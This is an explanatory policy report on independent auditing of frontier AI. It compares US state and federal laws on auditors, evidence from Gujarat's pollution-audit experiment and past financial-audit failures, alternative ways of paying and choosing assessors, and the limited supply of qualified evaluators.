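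Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois Act as closely following the definitions and structure of the other two laws. Illinois therefore added an audit to duties that developers already had to prepare for elsewhere.

### California's SB 813: designation without an obligation

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The law lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors that the state recognises as expert in AI risk. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework.

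The 2025 version of the bill would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by a model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A January 2026 version would have created a state commission, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, as the bill's source. A later version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required the commission to write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems. Lawmakers removed the immunity and the commission before the bill passed.

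Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or ending one. Companies, universities, non-profits and individuals can all apply. The agency must consider whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and choose suitable metrics and methods
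- has enough people with technical expertise
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- is free from the assessed company's control and does not depend on it operationally

An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency can add details such as cooling-off periods, but the law does not require them.

It is also unclear whether an evaluator that never audits could qualify. The law defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. But under a later clause, the law does not require IVOs to perform such audits. The agency will have to reconcile these provisions before an evaluator like METR knows whether to apply.

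The procedures for suspension must consider poor adherence to standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, inadequate records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. If Irregular had been an IVO in 2026, the agency could have examined its isolation failures under the last two of these. But the law does not require the agency to inspect IVOs' work. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes in its governance and funding, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation.

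Developers do not have to hire an IVO, but the law gives them one modest reason to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to the identified standards is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. An audit that found an uncorrected fault could also help the person suing.

BSA, a software industry group, opposed creating a system to govern IVOs before the state had determined where independent verification was needed. It also warned that the system's credibility would depend on the quality of the assessors. The first complaint is partly justified, since the law creates a status that nobody has to use. But waiting also has a drawback, because if California or another state later requires assessments, it will need a way to identify competent assessors, and the agency has more than a year just to write the criteria.

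### AB 1405: a register of auditors

From January 1, 2029, the second law, AB 1405, prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit without registering with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A purely technical test, such as one of Irregular's hacking exercises, would probably fall outside this definition.

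To register, an auditor gives the agency its business details, the California laws it audits against, any accreditations, and a description of its services, procedures and the standards it applies. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law requires the members of each audit team to have the necessary knowledge and skills between them, but the agency does not have to check this before issuing a registration number.

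The rules on conflicts are more detailed than those in Illinois:

| Threat to independence | Rule in AB 1405 |
| --- | --- |
| Financial, business or employment ties | Barred if they would reasonably be expected to impair independence; a reasonable audit fee alone does not count |
| Auditing one's own work | Barred |
| Seeking a job with the audited company | Barred while the person is taking part in the audit |
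| Having recently worked there | Barred for 12 months for anyone who had a material part in what is being audited |

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law allows an auditor to start negotiating for a job with that company the day the audit ends.

Unlike other assessors, licensed accountants meet the law's rules on independence and competence if they follow their profession's own standards. When the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This arrangement avoids giving accounting firms two sets of rules, but the board may have little experience judging whether an accountant understood an AI system.

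For other auditors, a violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the attorney general, after notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest it. The agency may investigate when it receives a report of misconduct. New York City, which also relied on complaints, received very few. Complaints about lenient auditors may be even rarer in California because the audit report goes to the audited company, which has no reason to object to leniency. The best source of complaints is probably the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation if they report a violation.

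The register may also be expensive for small auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost the agency $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. The law lets the agency charge fees up to its reasonable costs but does not require the fees to cover all of them.

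### What Newsom asked his experts

Newsom also assembled a group of experts to advise on the questions the two laws leave open. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the group was to recommend, in a report due in November 2026, whether California should require the most advanced developers to have embedded evaluators and whether it should set standards for an adequate AI audit.

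The recommended requirement for embedded evaluators would create the demand that SB 813 lacks, and could protect evaluators from being sent away after a critical report. The recommended audit standards would help even without that requirement, because Illinois auditors must follow best practices from 2028 and a Californian standard could make those practices specific. Neither recommendation would bind developers without new legislation or rules.

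### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, as announced in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would combine compulsory assessment with licensing. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, summarises the main parts:

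- "Very large" frontier developers would undergo continuing assessment by licensed IVOs, which would check that their frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risks.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- Federal law would override state laws that impose new duties on developers about risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

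An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework. A federal IVO would have to go further and judge whether the framework was good enough. In the earlier example, the IVO could object to the 20-percentage-point limit itself.

Fewer companies would need a federal assessment, however. According to PolicyRisk, another tracking service, a very large developer is one with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A developer with $1 billion in revenue in each of those three years would need a yearly audit in Illinois but no federal assessment. If the federal law displaced the Illinois audit, that company might not have to undergo any outside assessment. The California laws might survive because they mostly regulate assessors, not developers.

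LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that Ted Lieu, a Democratic co-chair of the House AI caucus, had called in September for a committee vote. If Congress passes a law with equivalent audits, the Illinois Act lets the state accept compliance with that law in place of its own requirements.

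### Regulatory markets and Fathom's version

The idea behind licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) is that governments should decide how safe AI has to be and private organisations should work out how to check it. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic set out one version, called regulatory markets, in 2023. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the reasoning is that legislators understand frontier systems less well than developers do, and that rules written in advance cannot keep up with the technology. Private regulators are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to improve their methods.

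Suppose the government decides that no model may give a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon. One private regulator might test models for this with volunteers in a laboratory, and another with automated questions graded by experts. Each developer would choose and pay a regulator. The government would check whether each regulator's clients met the standard, and take away the licence of any regulator whose clients did not.

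Fathom turned a similar idea into model legislation. Developers in Fathom's version join voluntarily and get partial liability protection in return, according to policy analyst Keller Scholl in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Scholl adds that Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator penalize its clients, but that the only meaningful penalty available to Fathom's IVOs would cut off their own income. An IVO that found a moderate problem would have to either accept the developer's promise to fix it or lose a client.

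The enacted laws contain only parts of the theory. SB 813 provides for designated assessors but sets no required outcome and offers no liability shield. Illinois requires developers to use assessors but doesn't license the assessors. Connecticut may come closest to Fathom's version. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Connecticut's new pilot lets the state approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help developers in court without fully protecting them. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. The FRONTIER Act would both license assessors and require developers to use them, and CNBC (2026) reports that Fathom helped to draft it.

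### Competition on speed and leniency

Scholl argues that independent verification organizations chosen by developers would do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and price, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Even developers that care about safety have a reason to want a mild report. The law firm Cooley warns its clients that audit reports can become roadmaps for regulators and evidence in lawsuits.

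Competition on speed is not always harmful, since an IVO that automated the tedious parts of a test could be both faster and better. Fathom presents the FRONTIER Act as the start of a competitive marketplace. For that marketplace to reward IVOs that are both fast and careful, the government must be able to tell them from IVOs that save time by skipping tests. Otherwise, careful IVOs will lose customers to those that skip tests.

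Supporters reply that the government would control licensing. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that oversight was essential because evaluators who depend on developers for revenue might otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff". Losing its licence would end an IVO's business, so that threat could outweigh the income from any one client.

That threat works best when failures are frequent and visible. Catastrophes are rare, so an IVO can be lenient for years without a client causing one. Suppose a careful IVO's client has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lenient IVO's client has a 3% chance. Over five years, there is about an 82% chance that neither client causes one. A government that judged IVOs only by catastrophes would therefore usually see no difference between the two.

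The government would therefore have to inspect how IVOs work, for example by repeating a sample of their tests. That requires technical staff, whose scarcity was part of the argument for private regulators. Inspecting IVOs would take far fewer staff than assessing every developer directly, so scarcity is still a reason to use private regulators, but licensing cannot entirely replace public expertise. SB 813 allows IVOs to be suspended for poor procedures without waiting for harm, though whether those procedures are discovered depends on how the agency uses its powers.

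Revocation is also harder when there are few licence holders. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of having too few left. If Connecticut approved five IVOs and only three were competent in biological risks, revoking the licence of one of those three would remove a third of the assessors in that field. Officials would be tempted to give a warning instead, and the IVO would know it. Scholl's objection is therefore strongest in the early years, when the market is small and governments have the least practice in judging assessors.

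### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Evaluators also worry about losing access, according to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assembly member who wrote AB 1405. She told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A licence would not remove that worry, even if evaluators did not compete on price.

AB 1405 does little to address assessors' fear of losing access. It bans ties that would impair independence, but it treats reasonable pay for an audit as acceptable and does not restrict companies from changing auditors. The Illinois Act helps more, since it gives whoever performs the audit a right to the necessary materials. But the developer chooses the auditor again each year, so auditors fear losing the contract instead. Evaluators who test models outside the yearly audit still need the developer's permission.

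Revoking licences would not help much either, because a regulator can seldom prove that an evaluator left out a sentence. Protecting evaluators would be more useful. Illinois could require multi-year appointments, or make developers explain publicly why they replaced an auditor. Published audit reports must carry the lead auditor's signature, so outsiders may at least notice if a developer changes auditors after a harsh report.

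Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan also worries about tests performed for show, but thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Both may be right, because companies may respond differently to a legal requirement. A developer that had invited METR might become more guarded once the audit could lead to a penalty, while one that would never have invited an assessor would have to open its records.

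### Whether the dates fit

| Law or bill | Demand for assessors | Supply of assessors | Main date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit of large frontier developers | No licensing or register | Audit duty from January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | State designates IVOs | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | None | Auditors must register; no competence test | January 1, 2029 |
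| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | None | — |
| Connecticut pilot | Voluntary, with some benefit in court | State may approve up to five IVOs | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Continuing assessment of very large developers | Federal licences for IVOs | Not enacted |

Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on the same day that California's criteria for IVOs are due. California will then need time to receive and judge applications, so an auditor hired early in 2028 is unlikely to have a Californian designation unless the agency finishes well ahead of its deadline. Illinois does not require a designation, but one would have been useful evidence of the "demonstrated competence" that it does require. Without it, developers will have to judge auditors' competence themselves in the first year, when they have the fewest past audits to compare.

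AB 1405 has a smaller timing problem. The agency must open the register by January 1, 2029. On that date it begins issuing registration numbers, and unregistered auditors must stop work. If the register opens only at the deadline, no auditor will be registered when the ban takes effect. Audits required by laws already in force by then can continue, because AB 1405 may not impede or delay them, but a company that has booked a voluntary audit for that January might have to wait.

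## What payment does to auditors, and the alternatives

Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as employers and vendors do under New York City's hiring law. Most other industries use this auditee-pays model too. The best evidence of its effect on auditors' findings comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed how some pollution auditors were selected and paid, and compared their reports with those of auditors under the old system.

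### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that are likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study normally hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater. The firm then sent its report to the plant and the state regulator.

The rules already included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit team members needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

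The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new arrangement in 2009 and 2010:

- A lottery chose the auditor, and the plant had to accept the result.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
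- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, where auditors had no warning of the checks. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range just below it. An auditor who invents a reading slightly under the limit saves the cost of measuring, and probably attracts less attention than one who reports a very low reading.

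Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen or paid them. The improvement therefore did not come only from the experiment attracting firms that were more honest.

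Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The size of this difference is less certain than the fall in false reports, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings roughly halves the difference.

Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that risked severe penalties.

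### Which change made auditors honest

The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central pool and how much from the lottery or the repeat measurements.

The changes also reinforce one another. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who gets the job, a lenient auditor will get more work. If auditors are assigned by lottery but the plant can bargain over the fee, the auditor may not earn enough to take the measurements. With higher pay but no repeat measurements, a dishonest auditor could keep the extra money and go on inventing results.

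Two comparisons suggest that checking auditors' work mattered as well as changing who paid them. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new arrangement rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. There were also tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system soon after a college checked their work. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time.

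Gujarat later adopted much of the package. Software has assigned auditors at random since 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, a research network whose members ran the experiment. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. Academic auditors also recheck the work under the revised scheme, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, published by 3ie, which funded the experiment. Neither account reports whether audits across the state became more accurate.

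India's national rules now provide for random assignment too, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system still needs pooled fees, so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

3ie attributes Gujarat's reform partly to broad agreement among industry, auditors and the regulator that the old audits did not work. A similar reform may be harder in AI, because new laws still let developers choose their auditors and developers have less reason to give that up.

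### What carries over to AI

The closest match in AI is probably the auditing of hiring software in New York City. Employers have reason to fear a low impact ratio, and a second auditor could repeat the calculation from the same records. The city could draw auditors from a list, set the fee and recheck one audit in five. Rechecking would catch invented figures and arithmetic errors, but it would also have to cover how the auditor selected the data. It would not affect employers that never order an audit.

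Paying for accuracy would be much harder in tests of frontier models. Two college teams that measure the same pipe with the same equipment should get similar readings, but two good evaluators can get different scores from the same model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that moving from a single model to a system of several agents adds many more sources of variation.

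An accuracy bonus could penalize the better evaluator. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can plan a serious cyberattack, but the person checking the work fails to get the same result. A formula like Gujarat's would cut the first evaluator's pay even though the finding was correct. It would be fairer to have someone else rerun the same test on a saved version of the model. This would expose fabricated results, but not a badly designed test.

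A central pool also would not remove evaluators' fear of losing access to a developer's next model. To protect that access, they would still need a legal right to it or a contract that the developer could not easily end.

The 29% rate of false reports comes from Gujarat, where auditors did cheap, routine work and the regulator barely reviewed their reports, so it is not an estimate for AI. A well-known AI evaluator that invented results would risk its reputation. Duflo and colleagues think reputation may work better in markets with few auditors, but they add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

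### Shopping for credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade their safety. Scholl writes that when someone at an agency thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the safest grade, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor. This could lower standards without any agency agreeing to lie, because strict agencies lost business to lenient ones. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

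Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that support this account. Griffin and Tang found that, at one rating agency, the team monitoring securities judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and that the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by the companies and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Neither study randomly assigned who paid, so both are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but they show a similar pattern among highly trained professionals.

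In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required payment for ratings up front. A bank could no longer wait to see a rating before paying for it, but it could still take its next security to another agency. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, restricted the additional services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated. Under both reforms, companies still chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

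### Arthur Andersen's consulting fees

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions of dollars from advising it. Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Consulting fees give an auditor more to lose than the audit fee alone. If a firm earns $1 million a year from auditing a client and $3 million from advising it, a harsh report puts all $4 million at risk. A rule that fixed only the audit fee would leave most of the incentive to be lenient in place.

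Enron's collapse in 2001 destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. The other clients of its auditor, Andersen, then left because Andersen's reputation was damaged, but this came too late to help the people who had relied on its audits.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. It also gave the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board the power to investigate and fine auditors and to decide who may audit listed companies. Companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

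It is harder to tell whether these reforms worked than whether Gujarat's did. Congress changed the rules for listed companies generally, without a randomly selected comparison group, and a scandal on that scale might have made auditors more careful anyway. Scholl doubts that penalties deter much, noting that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined just $745,000, but one small fine is weak evidence about the average audit. The reforms also did not test what happens when a company loses control over who audits it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any market that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

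Enron's history is a reason to look at all the income an AI assessor gets from a developer, not just its assessment fee. Anthropic's payments to Accenture, which also sells AI-based services, raise this concern, as does AIUC's practice of both testing agents and selling insurance for them.

### Who would pay and who would choose

Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to the auditee-pays model in an appendix: payment by insurers, funds run by regulators, industry levies, and payments from large customers in high-stakes fields. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend a single model because there is little evidence on which works. Two of the paper's authors work for AIUC, which would benefit from a larger role for insurers.

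The appendix is mostly about who pays auditors. In Gujarat, the researchers also stopped plants from choosing their own auditors, so a reform that changed only the payer might achieve much less. The table compares five alternatives by who pays the auditor and who chooses them.

| Alternative | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | New source of bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled industry fund | Developers together | The fund | Leniency about faults that all developers share |
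| Government funding | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | A public agency | Pressure from politicians |
| Philanthropy | Foundations and other donors | Donors, when they decide whom to fund | Attention to the risks donors care about |
| Random assignment | The developer or a pool | A lottery | Little direct bias, but a risk of unsuitable assessors |
| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer | Attention to losses the insurer has to cover |

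Large customers could also pay. A group of hospitals, for example, could hire an assessor to test a diagnostic system before any of them bought it. The hospitals would have good reason to want accurate results about their own patients, but less reason to pay for tests of harm to people who never use the system.

### A pooled industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund, to which developers would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $20 billion would pay $10 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications, and select and pay the assessors. Assessors would move to a different developer after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

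The plan is modelled on the boiler inspectors of 19th-century Germany. After an explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first of the TÜVs, inspection organisations that now check products including cars and medical devices. However, strict inspections were in a factory owner's own interest because a boiler explosion could cost them the factory, whereas an AI developer may bear only a small part of the harm if its model helps someone attack a hospital.

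The fund would prevent a developer from dismissing an assessor over one bad report, but it would still depend on the industry as a whole. If its assessors concluded that every major developer was releasing models too quickly, the developers could all reduce their contributions the following year. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to help start the fund, which would give developers early influence over its rules. A law that fixed the contributions would better protect the assessors from such pressure.

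The fund could also favour established developers over new ones. If their representatives helped approve the testing methods, they might prefer ones their own models already handled well. Koivula and Tlaie would include civil society groups and academics to balance industry's influence, and they expect an independent administrator to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money.

### Public money and donations

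A public agency can choose assessors without fear of losing a developer's business. It could employ them itself, as the UK's AI Security Institute does on about £66 million a year, or keep a list of assessors like Gujarat's and collect a fixed fee from developers. If the agency also had legal powers over developers, it could secure access to unreleased models, which money alone cannot guarantee.

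The main danger is political pressure. President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An agency in a government that wants AI companies to grow quickly may hesitate to publish an alarming result. It might also exaggerate a danger to protect its budget. Scholl rejects the idea that independent testing can insulate facts from politics, noting that vaccines remain a political issue even though they are safe. A levy fixed by law would protect an agency's income, but politicians could still replace its leaders.

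Donations let an assessor work without developers' fees or politicians' approval. But foundations can change their priorities, and Koivula and Tlaie consider this funding too unpredictable and too small for the amount of testing needed. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model".

Donors may also influence which questions assessors ask. A foundation worried about human extinction might pay to test models for biological weapons risks and deception, but not to test hiring software for bias. Other harms could then go unexamined, even if the funded tests are sound. Donors can also have personal ties to developers, as critics of METR's early funding have pointed out.

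### Drawing assessors at random

Assigning assessors by lottery prevents a developer from shopping for a lenient one. It can work even if the developer pays, as long as the fee is fixed in advance and high enough for a proper assessment. But a fixed fee is harder to set for AI than for textile plants, because testing a small chatbot may take days and testing a frontier model may take months.

The lottery also needs enough qualified assessors. Suppose six firms can test a model's hacking ability, but one advises the developer, another employs people who recently left it, and a third is busy. That leaves three, which may not be equally good. A lottery that included weak firms could send an unreleased model to an assessor that could not contain it. Licensing could keep such firms out, but strict requirements would also shrink the pool.

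An assessor also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work, and drawing a new assessor every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when the work is complex and has high start-up costs, as in financial audits. Three-year assignments would suit AI for the same reason, but they would give assessors more time to become friendly with the staff whose work they assess. Even a randomly chosen assessor might hope for a later job or consulting contract from the developer, so the lottery would still need rules on both.

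### Making insurers responsible for assessment

The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers stake their own money on their risk assessments. AIUC's founders make a similar argument for their own policies. Another article from the institute gives the example of car insurers, which pay for driver training and research on safer headlights because fewer accidents mean fewer claims.

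Supporters also cite fire insurance. Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia company, founded in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick, according to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, a Transformer essay by authors from AIUC. But fires were common, so an insurer could soon learn which houses burned. An insurer can learn about an AI agent's wrong refunds in the same way, but not about a catastrophe that has never happened.

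The insurance available for AI is also far too small for the largest developers. Their potential liabilities run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to specialist insurers cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Munich Re, which insures AI errors, offers policies of up to $50 million. The chief executive of another insurer said that cover on the scale the biggest developers want does not exist.

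A low limit also gives an insurer little reason to find out which failures could become catastrophes. With a $50 million policy, the insurer pays the same whether a failure costs $100 million or $10 billion, though it still has reason to test how often such failures happen. If lawmakers required $10 billion of cover and nobody sold it, developers would have to stop work. If lawmakers required only what was available, insurers would still have little reason to look for the worst risks. Some people in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses, but taxpayers would then bear the risks that most need assessing.

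Insurers may not investigate even the losses they do cover. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature but never developed the checks that would have let insurers make clients safer instead of just pricing the risk. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* suggests two reasons. Clients fear that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a claim dispute. It can also be safer for an insurer not to look for weaknesses, because it may be sued if it finds one and fails to act on it.

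A law could reduce these problems by requiring insurers to test the systems they cover and limiting how they use the results in disputes. Developers would still choose their insurer, and some would look for the one that asked the fewest questions. An overly lenient insurer would eventually lose money if claims were frequent, as they might be for customer-service agents. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, it would be better for a public agency to choose the assessors and pay them from a compulsory levy, because the agency would not need to wait for claims to reveal a careless assessor. But the agency would need to recheck some of the assessors' work itself, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

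## How many qualified assessors there are, and why the number grows slowly

Changing who pays assessors, or selecting them by lottery, helps only if there are enough competent ones to choose from. The best available counts cover different kinds of assessor, and adding them together would be misleading because an auditor of AI policies may not be able to test a model.

### Certifiers accredited for ISO/IEC 42001

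At least ten organisations hold accreditation to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. DEKRA (2025), DQS (2026), Perry Johnson Registrars and Sensiba have announced accreditation by ANAB, the American accreditation body, and Schellman advertises itself in its *ISO Certificate Directory* as the first firm ANAB accredited. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) has accredited LRQA, TÜV UK (UKAS, *Schedule of Accreditation*, 2026) and ISOQAR (Manufacturing Chemist, *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation*, 2026). Intertek SAI Global was the first to qualify with the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand. BSI (2026) holds accreditations from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch Accreditation Council, so adding up the three registers would count it three times.

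There are at least ten accredited certifiers, and there may be others because certifiers do not have to publicise their accreditation. More are seeking it. In September 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers close to accreditation and was working on 12 more. On September 29, 2026, ANAB listed four applicants for the AI standard.

This is a count of firms, so a firm with three qualified auditors counts the same as one with 300. It also leaves out everyone who audits AI without accreditation. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a certificate to that standard does not cover products or services, so even a hundred such certifiers might add little capacity for testing models.

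### Many assurance firms, few frontier evaluators

The wider market for AI assurance looks much bigger, but the term can cover both training managers to write AI policies and testing models for hacking ability. UKAS, describing government policy, puts the British market at £1 billion, a total that does not separate the two kinds of work. BSI has reported that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance services.

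There are far fewer specialist evaluators. METR has under 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and Vals AI, a start-up, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026. Vals mostly builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, so its growth adds little to the number of people who can test for catastrophic risks. These headcounts also include managers and other staff who do not run tests.

Governments employ evaluators too, including the 36 people in the evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office and staff at national bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, as in nuclear safety. They called this a rough first estimate and noted that the size of the AI industry does not necessarily determine how many audits it needs.

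A large market can exist alongside so few frontier evaluators because most customers do not need a frontier evaluator. An employer that wants an impact ratio needs someone who can handle its hiring data, and a company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate needs an auditor who can read its records. Even firms that do test models may not look for dangers. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates systems for clients, complained to Axios that many evaluations take a "performance-only view". He gave the example that they neglect how often models introduce vulnerabilities into software (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

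### Competition for people who learned their skills at developers

Assessors and developers want to hire the same people. Developers have raised tens of billions of dollars, employ thousands, and can offer shares that may become very valuable. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, who thinks very few people can answer the technical and governance questions that an independent verification organisation (IVO) would ask. Irwin warns that training more such people may take longer than many realise.

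The evidence that assessors are scarce is better than the evidence of why. In Legal 500's *Finding AI Governance Talent* (2026), a recruiter describes a search for consultants to assess a technology company's uses of AI against its own policies. The recruiter found only a handful of people already doing this work, and the few with deeper experience were expensive. But the search was for lawyers in India on temporary contracts, and many candidates were reluctant to leave permanent jobs. The account suggests that the shortage extends to ordinary governance work, but it doesn't show how much more an evaluator could earn at OpenAI. Later searches went much faster, partly because experience in privacy and risk assessment was useful for governance work. There may be no comparable group of people who could quickly learn to test frontier models.

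Some of the knowledge assessors need is hard to get outside a developer. In 2023, the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested Anthropic's models and, to stay impartial, told the company little about its methods. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reports that Anthropic later concluded that sharing more information beforehand would have helped the center find concerning behaviour. Anthropic has an interest in closer contact with its assessors, but its conclusion is plausible because the people who trained a model know where it tends to fail.

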